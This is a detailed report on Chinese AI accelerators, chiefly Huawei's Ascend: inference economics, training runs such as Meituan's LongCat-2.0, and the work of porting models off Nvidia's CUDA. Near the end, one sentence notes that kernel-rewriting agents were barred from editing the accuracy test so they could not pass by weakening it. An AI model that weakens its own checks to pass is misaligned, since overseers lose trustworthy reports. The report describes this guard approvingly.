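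The purchase price matters more. If a 950DT earns 37% as much as its rival, it is the better investment if it costs less than 37% as much to buy and run. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that it costs less than that in China, where a GB200 sells for three times the US price. With the hardware 60% busy, an Ascend 950 cluster would pay for itself in 11.4 months, about seven months sooner than a GB200 cluster, according to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). The estimate appears to rest on DeepSeek's notional revenue, so a cut in DeepSeek's prices would lengthen both payback periods. Much of the Ascend's advantage also comes from the scarcity of Nvidia chips in China, so it would shrink if Nvidia could sell there freely.

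### Other operators and other chips

MiniMax is the other company with a public result on the 950DT. It says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This compares different models as well as different chips, so M4's design could account for the whole result. For example, MiniMax moves part of the KV cache to solid-state drives because the Ascend has limited memory. V4.1 Flash generates more than five times as many tokens on the same chip when serving 64 users, so tokens per second per chip is a poor measure of the hardware.

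There is less evidence for chips from companies other than Huawei. Morgan Stanley reported in May 2026 that Cambricon's Siyuan 690 and the Ascend 950 generate 50% to 150% more tokens per second than the H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The article does not name the model or the load, and the H20's results vary so much with batch size that the comparison means little without them. The figure looks believable at least for the Ascend, since the older 910C beat the H20 by more than that when serving R1.

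Alibaba's T-Head says its Zhenwu M890 has three times the performance of its predecessor, a figure that doesn't show how it compares with Nvidia's chips. An employee of the Shanghai chipmaker Biren told Chu (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026) that the company's next chip, now in customer trials, performs as well as Nvidia's H200. Both are vendors' claims, and public measurements of Baidu's Kunlun chips seem even scarcer. Huawei's are the only Chinese chips with detailed results from a large live service.

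## How far have Chinese chips got in training?

Chinese chips can now pre-train a very large model from start to finish. Meituan showed this in June 2026 with LongCat-2.0, which it trained on more than 50,000 of them. The run took only a moderate amount of computing, though, and no company has yet shown that it can train a leading model this way.

### DeepSeek's failed run

The best-known earlier attempt failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Huawei's Ascend chips after Chinese officials encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

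The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and software worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's number format probably added to the work, because it trains its models in FP8, which Cunningham notes the Ascend 910C does not support.

The account relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by post-training an existing model, V3, so the R2 run may also have been post-training rather than pre-training. A failed first attempt is also weak evidence of what the chips can do after months of tuning.

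### Small and medium-sized runs

Several makes of Chinese chip can train small models. The JuZhou team trained an image generator with 0.39 billion parameters on 224 K100 accelerators from the chipmaker Hygon, according to its *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Based on the K100's specifications, the cluster has about the same peak 16-bit speed as 44 Nvidia H100s. The team measured its results on Nvidia V100s and generated its training images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, another developer's model. Its claim to have used only Chinese chips therefore covers the training runs but not everything that went into the model.

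Developers are also testing Chinese chips by training robotics models, because these models and their datasets are much smaller than those for language. In January 2026 the chipmaker Moore Threads and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained RoboBrain 2.5, which has 8 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 1,000 Moore Threads chips, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). Cambricon's chips seem to have made less progress in training. A large internet company that buys them told the same outlet that it uses them only for inference.

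Huawei's chips have the longest record of training larger models. The speech and AI company iFlytek began working with Huawei in 2023 and has trained its Spark models on Ascend clusters, the first of which had about 10,000 chips. At the peak, more than 1,000 engineers worked on the project at iFlytek's headquarters. Huawei also trains its own Pangu models, and reported an MFU of about 30% for Pangu Ultra on roughly 6,000 Ascends, which is respectable for a large mixture-of-experts model. But Huawei measured this itself, and its engineers know the chips better than any customer does.

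Baidu may have gone further with its own chips. 数智前线 reports that Baidu started up a cluster of 34,000 Kunlun chips in April 2025 and has used Kunlun chips to train important versions of its main model, including Ernie 5.1. The outlet does not specify whether this included pre-training. If it did, Baidu has moved a major model off Nvidia hardware.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, reportedly used Chinese chips for its image generator, GLM-Image, but this does not show that it pre-trains its main language models on Ascend chips. The newest of those models that can be examined is still consistent with training on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

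### Post-training DeepSeek V4 Pro

Post-training DeepSeek's V4 Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs was a harder test, because the engineers updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters. Developers often save memory by training only a small set of added parameters instead. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report by the AI training team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes the work.

The team at first reached an MFU of only 11.67% with openly available software. The chips spent 52.2% of their working time exchanging data. Nearly half of that time went to combining results from chips that were sharing a calculation or training on different data, and another 37% went to passing data between chips holding different layers. Sending tokens to their experts took only about 15%, which the team credits to the superpod's fast links.

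Another reason V4's sparse attention was slow is that it reads scattered pieces of earlier text. During these steps, the chips spent most of their time collecting data while their arithmetic units sat idle. The steps took about a quarter of the calculation time, more than the model's main matrix multiplications.

The team divided the work differently, coordinated the accelerators better with the ordinary processors, and rewrote the slowest code. These changes raised MFU to 34.22%, so the same chips did nearly three times as much useful work. The team's first result had therefore greatly understated what the Ascends could do.

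The run completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption, according to *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026). That is a short test of reliability, because if each chip failed once in five years on average, 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, and a run of about a day could easily finish without one.

The goal was also narrow, since the team wanted to improve V4 Pro at operations research, which covers planning problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team trained it on more text and then fine-tuned it on example answers, but did not use reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily.

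### How much computing LongCat-2.0 took

Pre-training LongCat-2.0 was a far larger job. According to the model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model learned from more than 35 trillion tokens. With about 48 billion parameters active for each token, the usual rule gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three times the training compute of Meituan's previous large model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives that model an average of 27 billion active parameters and more than 20 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

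To work out how long the LongCat-2.0 run took, Cunningham assumes chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, an MFU of 30%, and a cluster that makes progress 40% to 75% of the time. The base case is 1.7 million chip-days. A chip with a peak speed of 400 trillion operations per second gives the same result if it makes progress 57.5% of the time, the middle of that range:

useful work per chip per day = 400 trillion × 0.30 × 0.575 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

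1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.0 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

1.7 million chip-days ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 33 days

At 40% the run would take about 48 days, and at 75% about 26.

Meituan's own statements also suggest that pre-training took about a month. The company put it at "more than a month", according to 数智前线. The cluster processed over 1 trillion tokens a day when running steadily, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). At exactly 1 trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days.

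At that daily rate, each chip did about 67 trillion useful operations per second, or 17% of the assumed peak. Cunningham's 30% MFU and 57.5% productive time also multiply to 17%, so the cluster could have run at 30% MFU with a lot of lost time, or at about 17% with very little. Meituan describes 1 trillion tokens a day as the steady rate, so the lower MFU seems at least as likely.

About 9,000 H100s could have done the same work in 33 days at 40% MFU, not counting stoppages. Meituan therefore used five or six Chinese chips for every H100 it would have needed.

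### Fitting the model into small memories

Meituan's chips each had much less memory than the 80 GB of an H800, and memory was the main bottleneck. If they had 64 GB each, as the 910B does, the model's 16-bit weights alone would fill 50 of them. An ordinary optimiser would add four times as much data as the weights, bringing the total to 250 chips before counting gradients or intermediate results. The engineers therefore had to split each copy of the model across many chips without leaving them waiting for each other.

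They divided the work in six ways, according to a summary of Meituan's technical post in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026):

| Method | How the chips divide the work |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share one matrix multiplication |
| Context parallelism | Each chip handles part of a long text |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different experts |
| Data parallelism | Different groups of chips train on different texts |
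| Pipeline parallelism | Different chips hold different layers |
| Embedding parallelism | Several chips share one very large lookup table |

The first five are common in large training runs. Meituan added the sixth for a table of 135 billion parameters that stores information about short sequences of tokens. The model looks up a few entries for each token, which takes almost no arithmetic, so the table suits chips that are slow at arithmetic. But it takes up about 8% of the memory needed for the weights, which makes the memory shortage slightly worse.

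Other measures saved memory directly. Chips training on different texts normally keep identical copies of the optimiser's values, but the engineers split one copy among them. The software also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, which required extra arithmetic. When a chip was about to run out of memory, the software moved some of the chip's data elsewhere.

The attention design also had to suit the hardware. LongCat's sparse attention reads some of the earlier tokens in continuous blocks, which is faster than fetching scattered ones, and lets neighbouring layers share one selection of tokens. Meituan's researchers tested the method on models with 69 billion and 560 billion parameters in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026). They compared it with only one alternative on the larger model, partly because they lacked the computing power to test more.

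The cluster consisted of superpods of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each superpod and a slower network between them. This layout raised training speed by about 30%. Meituan developed the approach further for LongCat-2.5, released in November 2026 and also trained on Chinese chips, by keeping most of the heavy data exchange inside a superpod. In one long-text fine-tuning task, each chip processed 86% more than with a simpler arrangement, according to 秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*.

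### Keeping 50,000 chips running

If each chip failed once every five years, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure about every 53 minutes. Meituan built software to detect faults, redirect traffic around broken links and continue training with more or fewer chips. The company says the software and other changes cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%.

A flipped bit is harder to notice than a crash, because the chip keeps running and the wrong number spreads to the rest of the cluster. Meituan's software checked for such flips, and its engineers rewrote basic operations so that the same calculation always gave exactly the same result. This makes a faulty chip easier to find, since rounding differences can no longer explain a mismatch.

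Meituan reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable spikes in the model's error. Some chips must have failed during the run, so the claim probably means that the engineers never had to discard a stretch of training because the model itself had gone wrong. Outsiders cannot check this, but it would be a considerable achievement on hardware that DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found too unstable a year earlier.

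Experience probably explains much of the difference. Meituan's team started with about 1,000 Chinese chips in 2023 and solved many of the basic problems before attempting a model of this size. DeepSeek already had software tuned for Nvidia and wanted to keep up with the leading models, so it had less reason to spend years solving those problems.

### What Meituan did not disclose

Meituan has not named the chipmaker. In Chinese, it called the chips domestic, and Reuters quotes it as saying that it can now train large models on "domestic computing clusters". *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026) points out that Meituan's English launch post mentions only "AI ASICs" and "alternative hardware platforms".

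Meituan's cluster very likely used Huawei chips, because the company described improving how the cluster handled errors in HCCL, the software that Huawei's chips use to exchange data. 数智前线 also reports, from its own sources, that the cluster had 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

The exact chip model is less certain. Cunningham rules out the 910C because it has 128 GB of memory, which leaves the 910B or something similar. But a 910C consists of two dies with 64 GB each. Meituan's description of its superpods also matches Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which has 48 machines with eight 910Cs in each. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, it may have used about 25,000 910Cs. The time estimate would hardly change, because one 910C die has a peak speed of about 390 trillion operations per second.

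Meituan says that MFU improved "1.5 times" and that chip failures fell by 70%, but it does not give the before and after values for either. Cunningham attributes both gains to Huawei, while 杨 credits Meituan's own team. The English post also reports a 35% increase in training speed over a basic version of the software. None of these figures shows how the cluster compares with one built from Nvidia chips.

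Meituan's claim that it trained the model without Nvidia chips is better supported than its claims about training efficiency. DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in the published weights, while the efficiency claims still rest largely on Meituan's own account.

### How good the model is

On release, LongCat-2.0 was competitive with some leading models at programming and weaker in most other areas. The table shows percentage scores for five of the ten benchmarks on Meituan's model card.

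| Benchmark | What it tests | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing real software | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working through a command line | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding information online | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond | Advanced science questions | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.0 | 95.0 | 86.0 |

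Of the ten benchmarks, LongCat beat Opus 4.8 on three, including Meituan's own search benchmark. Meituan measured LongCat's scores itself and took many of the other models' scores from its rivals' reports, so the testing conditions may differ.

Independent results are less favourable. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave LongCat 78.0% on GPQA, about 11 points below Meituan's figure, according to *2.0* from the model directory LLMBase. Different settings could explain part of the gap. Cunningham says third-party tests put the model near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models.

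Meituan claims better results for LongCat-2.5, which has the same number of parameters as LongCat-2.0. The company places the new model between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released in May and July 2026. LongCat-2.5 scored 38.5 on Terminal Bench v4.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol and below Opus 5, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). By these tests, Meituan was about four to six months behind Anthropic's releases. The gap may be larger, since LongCat-2.0 scored much lower in independent tests than in Meituan's own.

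Benchmarks are only indirect evidence about the chips, because a model's quality also depends on its data, design and developers' skill. Meituan says that Chinese chips now calculate accurately enough to train large models, and LongCat's scores are consistent with that. The chips' main disadvantage is that each one provides little computing power.

### What a larger run would need

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI very probably trained on Nvidia Blackwells, gives an idea of how much compute the next step would take. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, more than twice as many as LongCat. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat, and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual rule gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵.

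Cunningham then estimates how long a run of this size would take:

| Cluster | Time for the final pre-training run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

The range for 50,000 Ascends is wide because nobody knows how efficiently such a cluster would run or how much time it would lose to failures. The estimates depend just as much on the amount of training text. If Moonshot used twice as much as Cunningham assumes, every training time in the table would double.

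Even K3 is not an especially large run by this measure. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times Cunningham's figure for K3 and ten times LongCat's. At the same efficiency, a run of that size would take 50,000 950DTs about 200 days. A developer could wait that long, but its competitors would probably release several new models in the meantime.

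The final run is also only a small part of the work. Developers first train many smaller models to compare designs and datasets, and they post-train the model afterwards. Cunningham estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model.

A K3-scale run takes about 2.45 million chip-days on Ascend 950DTs, so the whole project would take at least 12 million. That is about 245 days of continuous use for 50,000 chips, or about four months for 100,000. These figures fit Cunningham's conclusion that a mostly Chinese K3-scale project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year.

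Many of the experiments are small enough to run on separate clusters or older Nvidia chips, so a company could reserve its largest group of Ascends for the final run. But a shortage of computing power for experiments also affects the final model, because developers can test fewer ideas before committing to a design. Meituan's limited comparison of attention methods is a small example.

### DeepSeek's plan for V5

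DeepSeek may be the next to try training on Chinese chips. It will train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed industry sources cited by the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily, whose report is covered in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The plan is more plausible than it would have been in 2025. Unlike the 910C, the Ascend 950 supports FP8, so DeepSeek can keep the number format it already uses for training. The post-training of V4 Pro also showed that Ascends can run the training calculations for one of DeepSeek's largest models at a reasonable MFU, though only on about 1,000 chips. LongCat's training showed that a cluster of about 50,000 Chinese chips can stay productive for a month.

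DeepSeek would need many more chips than it is known to have. If the 16,000 Huawei accelerators reportedly allocated to it were all 950DTs, a K3-scale training run would occupy all of them for about 150 days. DeepSeek also needs Ascends to serve its users, so the plan probably depends on the much larger cluster it is reportedly preparing to build.

A failed training run would also be harder to recover from than in 2025, when DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek still has its older Hopper chips, but the US rule of November 2026 limits the chips it can rent abroad.

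## What does it take to move software from Nvidia to Chinese chips?

To move a model to a Chinese chip, engineers have to replace or rewrite much of the software between the model and the hardware. This can take a few developers several weeks, or a team of ten more than half a year. Running a well-known open model is usually easier than moving a company's whole training system. Most of the public evidence concerns Huawei's Ascend chips.

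### The layers between a model and a chip

Developers write most models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework. PyTorch breaks a model's code into operators, which are standard operations such as multiplying two matrices. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on a particular kind of chip. If the model runs on several chips, a communication library moves data between them.

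CUDA and CANN are each a collection of software that covers several of these layers.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Groups users' requests and manages KV caches | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM with a plugin, vLLM-Ascend |
| Framework | Turns a model's code into operators | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, torch_npu, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
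| Operator library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuBLAS and others | CANN's operator library |
| Compiler | Combines operators and produces instructions for the chip | NVCC, TorchInductor | CANN's compilers |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

A developer who moves from Nvidia to Ascend can keep most of the PyTorch code, because torch_npu matches PyTorch's operators to kernels in CANN. However, engineers have to rewrite hand-tuned CUDA kernels because the chips are organized differently. A CUDA kernel describes the work of a single thread, and an Nvidia chip runs thousands of those threads at once. An Ascend core has one unit for matrix multiplication, another for simpler operations on vectors (lists of numbers), and an engine that moves data between memories, as Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, explains in *On the Limitations of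 Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*.

### When an operator is missing or slow

New model designs bring operators that existing libraries don't yet contain. If the chip has no kernel for one of them, the model may crash, or the software may fall back on a slower method, such as a chain of simpler operators.

One slow operator can spoil the whole port. Suppose an operator normally takes 2% of the time needed for each token, and the fallback takes 100 times as long:

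new time per token = 0.98 + (0.02 × 100) = 2.98 times the old time

The chip now does a third as much work in the same time, even though the kernels that took up 98% of the original running time are as fast as before.

Chains of small operators are slow because each one reads its input from memory and writes its result back. A fused kernel that does three operations at once needs one read and one write instead of three of each. Starting a kernel also takes time. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that V4's design would have produced hundreds of small operators, and that the checks before each call took tens or hundreds of microseconds. At 50 microseconds each, the checks for 300 calls could add 15 milliseconds, almost as long as an H20 takes to read all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek replaced most of the small operators with fused kernels and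 cut the checks to under a microsecond per call.

The clearest measurement of how much fallbacks slow a model comes from an American chip, AMD's MI355X. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, V4-Pro generated only one or two tokens per second per user on this chip. About a month later, the same chip produced more than 100 times as much output. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, attribute almost all of the gain to AMD's engineers replacing fallbacks with proper kernels. Nvidia's chips ran V4 well from the first day with both vLLM and SGLang.

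### Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on 16 Ascends

Yu's field study, published in July 2026, describes a port to Ascend in detail. It covers two jobs on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 GB of memory. In the first, Yu used an 8-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash (about 300 GB) to grade answers from twenty other language models for safety and values. In the second, Yu joined V4 Flash to an image-reading component to answer questions about medical images and other pictures. The combined model used 16-bit weights and took up about 540 GB.

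Both jobs worked only after Yu made twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend's source code. Some faults appeared only after a normal start. In one case, the software reserved memory for sparse attention only if it detected a text-only model, so the image model crashed on its first real request.

Yu sorts the problems into eight classes:

| Class | Example | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operators and features | The crash on the first real request | Twelve patches, applied at every start |
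| Dividing a model in several ways at once | Corrupted output with no error message | Fewer ways of dividing it, with two speed features switched off |
| Faults in kernels | Device errors that stopped the service under load | Automatic restarts and fewer simultaneous requests |
| Combining operators in advance | A built-in warning of hangs and memory errors | Running operators one at a time for the image model |
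| Advanced features | Unreliable drafting of extra tokens | Switching drafting off when unstable |
| Speed and scale | Falling output once requests passed a low limit | A fixed, modest load |
| Monitoring | Logs that could not distinguish a hang from slow preparation | An external program that checks the service |
| Fragmented software | Settings that work with only one version | Keeping every version fixed |

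Dividing the image model between devices was difficult, partly because V4 Flash's attention calculations come in groups, which limited tensor parallelism (sharing each matrix multiplication) to eight devices. The 300 GB grading model fits in the 512 GB of memory that eight devices have together, so Yu could run two groups of eight, each handling its own requests. The 540 GB image model does not fit, so Yu had to add pipeline parallelism, with half of the layers on each group of eight. The eight-device limit matters more on chips with less memory. Eight Nvidia H100s have 640 GB together and could have held the image model's weights without pipeline parallelism, though with little room for anything else.

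Splitting the layers exposed the fault that corrupted the output. V4 keeps several parallel versions of each token's intermediate result and passes them all from layer to layer. At the boundary between the two groups of devices, the plugin merged these versions into one and made identical copies of it for the next group. The later layers therefore worked on the wrong numbers, but the model kept producing text without crashing. Yu corrected the code so that all the versions crossed the boundary and merged only after the last layer. The vendor's tests had missed the fault because they kept all the layers in one group, so this code had never run.

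Yu recommends finding such faults by running the same input through the model and a trusted version of it, then comparing the results layer by layer. The repaired image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test that combines pictures and questions, and matched or beat the reference version.

Silent corruption also happens on Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, was written for a model width of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the engine's default settings produced corrupted answers. Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead, but Yu had no equally good alternative and had to repair the plugin.

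The device faults were harder to fix. Under sustained load, the Ascends sometimes stopped with an error indicating that a kernel had tried to access a nonexistent memory address. The fault killed the process running the model. The error codes did not identify the cause, and Yu could not reproduce the fault reliably. As a workaround, a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

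A restart took several minutes because the software had to prepare its operators and convert data to 8 bits before it could serve users. At five minutes per restart, one fault a day would take up about 0.3% of the machine's time, and one an hour about 8%. Yu shows that the service needed constant supervision but does not report how often the faults occurred, so the amount of lost work is unknown.

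Total output from the grading model peaked at about four streams of requests. At six, dozens of requests were waiting, more failed, and total output fell. Yu blames the operator library and the scheduler. The chips can probably handle more, since DeepSeek's own software serves dozens of users on each of the newer Ascend 950DTs. But Yu did not run the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so the study doesn't show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the older hardware or the unusual workload.

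The study also covers only one machine and two models that use the least mature parts of the software, and a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble. Yu used version 0.13 of the plugin. According to vLLM's *Release Notes* (2026), version 0.20.2 added complete support for DeepSeek V4 on 3 June, and vLLM extended this to the Ascend 950 two weeks later. Some of Yu's patches may already be unnecessary, but later versions still had faults of the same kinds. vLLM lists known problems including hangs with very long prompts, loss of numerical precision, and start-up failures with V4 Flash when operators use an experimental feature.

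### How much a move costs

The best-known estimate is that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. A researcher gave this figure to the South China Morning Post for a 10 August 2026 article on why Chinese companies still train their top models on Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). The estimate concerns a project that already runs on Nvidia's software, mainly for training. It does not mean that Ascend chips cost 50% more to run, and it is unclear whether it includes extra hardware. It is one person's judgement, so it is better treated as a rough indication.

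The article also estimates that moving an open model such as DeepSeek's might take a few developers several extra weeks, because they can change the code and reuse other people's work. A difficult move could take about ten engineers more than half a year. UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, another summary of the article, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a difficult case. K3's weights are public, so the difficulty must come from the code and methods that Moonshot has kept private.

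If "a few developers" means three people for a month, the easy move takes three person-months and the difficult one more than 60. At an assumed $200,000 a year per engineer, the difficult move costs about $1 million, far less than renting the chips for a training run like V4-Pro's. The lost time may matter more than the money, as with a failed run.

Ten engineers may also be too few for a company starting from scratch. iFlytek's move to Ascend needed more than 1,000 engineers at its peak, although iFlytek had less existing work to build on. The work continues after the first successful run. Yu found that each new version of the plugin could require new patches, settings and another round of tests.

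Some operators have little choice about switching to domestic chips. The Chinese government requires publicly funded AI data centres to use at least 50% domestic chips, and many of these centres have struggled with the software, according to Zafar in *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*.

### Tools that reduce the work

PyTorch compatibility removes the most visible part of the job, because researchers can keep writing in a framework they know. But torch_npu can only use the kernels that CANN contains, so it helps most with established models and least with new designs, which leading developers spend their time on.

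Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. With the source code, a customer can in principle find and repair a faulty kernel without waiting for Huawei, but most customers don't have the specialists to do this. Yu repaired the plugin, which is written at a higher level, but restarted after kernel faults instead of repairing the kernels.

Plugins connect serving engines to different chips, much as torch_npu does for PyTorch. Huawei contributed a mechanism to vLLM that lets chipmakers connect their own software. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that one of Huawei's engineers compared it to a universal socket. An operator can then keep the same commands and much of the same system on either make of chip. The comparison leaves out how much software the connection requires. vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of vLLM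 with separate code, and most of Yu's problems came from combinations of features that this code did not yet handle.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagOS is open-source software that supports 35 chips from 21 makers. Chi and Xu report in the state-run Global Times that new models can run on 12 of those chips within a day. This helps small chipmakers that cannot adapt every new model themselves. But a model can run on a chip within a day and still be far too slow to serve users, as V4-Pro was on AMD's chips.

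TileLang is a language for writing the kernels themselves. A chip has a small amount of very fast memory beside its arithmetic units, so a good kernel divides large matrices into tiles that fit there. The programmer specifies which tiles to load and what to calculate with them, and the compiler works out most of the instructions and memory layout for the chip. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's fused kernels in TileLang and found that they could compete with hand-written CUDA and give bit-for-bit identical results. Matching results make it much easier to find errors like the one in Yu's pipeline.

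A version of TileLang for Ascend chips has been public since 29 September 2025, with support from Huawei and Peking University, according to SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend by tile-ai*. A year later, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main libraries, which cover matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. DeepSeek and Huawei developed these versions together, along with a system of 128 linked Ascend 950s, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek said TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA.

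In one of these libraries, TileKernels, the same Python commands now run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the software selects the right kernels automatically. DeepSeek says it has used all of these kernels in its own training and inference. This is close to what a company with a mixture of chips needs, but engineers still have to write and tune code for each chip, although TileLang reduces the work. CodeKK's *TileKernels* describes the Ascend support as a second backend (a separate set of code for that hardware), and DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of its matrix and communication libraries in separate repositories.

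The new code also doesn't support older chips. TileKernels requires Huawei's Ascend 950 or an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell chip, so it can't run on the hundreds of thousands of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in China, or on the country's Nvidia A100s.

AI systems may take over some of the remaining work. *SLAI T-Rex*, which describes post-training V4 Pro on Ascends, presents agents that rewrite a kernel, run it on a real chip, check the answer and measure the speed. The agents cannot edit the accuracy test, so they cannot pass by weakening it. They cut a common matrix kernel's running time by 6.55% by changing only how it divides its data into tiles, a modest gain on code that already worked. Agents would save far more labour if they could write the operators that new models need, since ports tend to stall when these are missing.

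### Early access to DeepSeek V4

Chipmakers can also start adapting software before a model is public. DeepSeek spent several months working with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of V4's code and test it, according to Republic World's *DeepSeek's More Advanced V4 AI Model Could Run on Huawei Chips*. Khaleej Times' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips, so large customers were waiting for this work.

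Huawei presented its support for V4 within hours of the model's release, according to Chow and Chen of the South China Morning Post. TrendForce (2026) reports that Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also supported the model at launch, and that Cambricon published its code. This was clear progress after DeepSeek's failed R2 run, but only in inference.

At first, early access helped the chipmakers more than it helped other developers. DeepSeek designed a way to send tokens to their experts while the chips were still calculating, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. It tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips but initially published only the version for Nvidia's CUDA.

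### DeepSeek's part in designing Huawei's chips

DeepSeek now seems to be influencing the hardware as well. Two people familiar with the work told The Information that DeepSeek was helping to shape Huawei's future AI chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*). The two companies reportedly work together more closely than a supplier and customer usually do (Hess (2026), *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). The account depends on anonymous sources, and neither company has published a list of changes that DeepSeek requested.

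DeepSeek's published advice to chipmakers gives some idea of what it might want. One suggestion concerns the balance between arithmetic and links. For each token that V4-Pro sends to an expert, the chips do 6 × h × d operations and move 3 × h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d is the width of the expert. Dividing one by the other gives:

operations per byte = 2 × d = 2 × 3,072 = 6,144

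Data transfer adds no time if a chip does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to move one byte, because the transfer can happen during the calculation. An Ascend 950DT, which does 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second, would need links that carry about 131 gigabytes per second to meet that limit. Faster links would not speed up this part of V4, and DeepSeek advises chip designers to use the space for something else.

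DeepSeek also asks for more spare power, because its fused kernels keep arithmetic, memory and links busy at the same time, which can make a chip slow down. Another proposal is that model developers replace a common function that uses exponentials and division with a simpler one. This could particularly help Ascend chips, which run such functions on vector units that are weaker than their matrix units.

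China Telecom has already adapted a model to that weakness. It built the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview with Huawei's engineers, who changed both the model's design and the training software to suit 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. These changes made training 15% to 30% faster, according to Chi and Xu. The team used MindSpore throughout, so it did not need PyTorch compatibility. A company that designs a model for Ascend from the start avoids much of the work of porting, but it may face the same work if it wants to go back to Nvidia.

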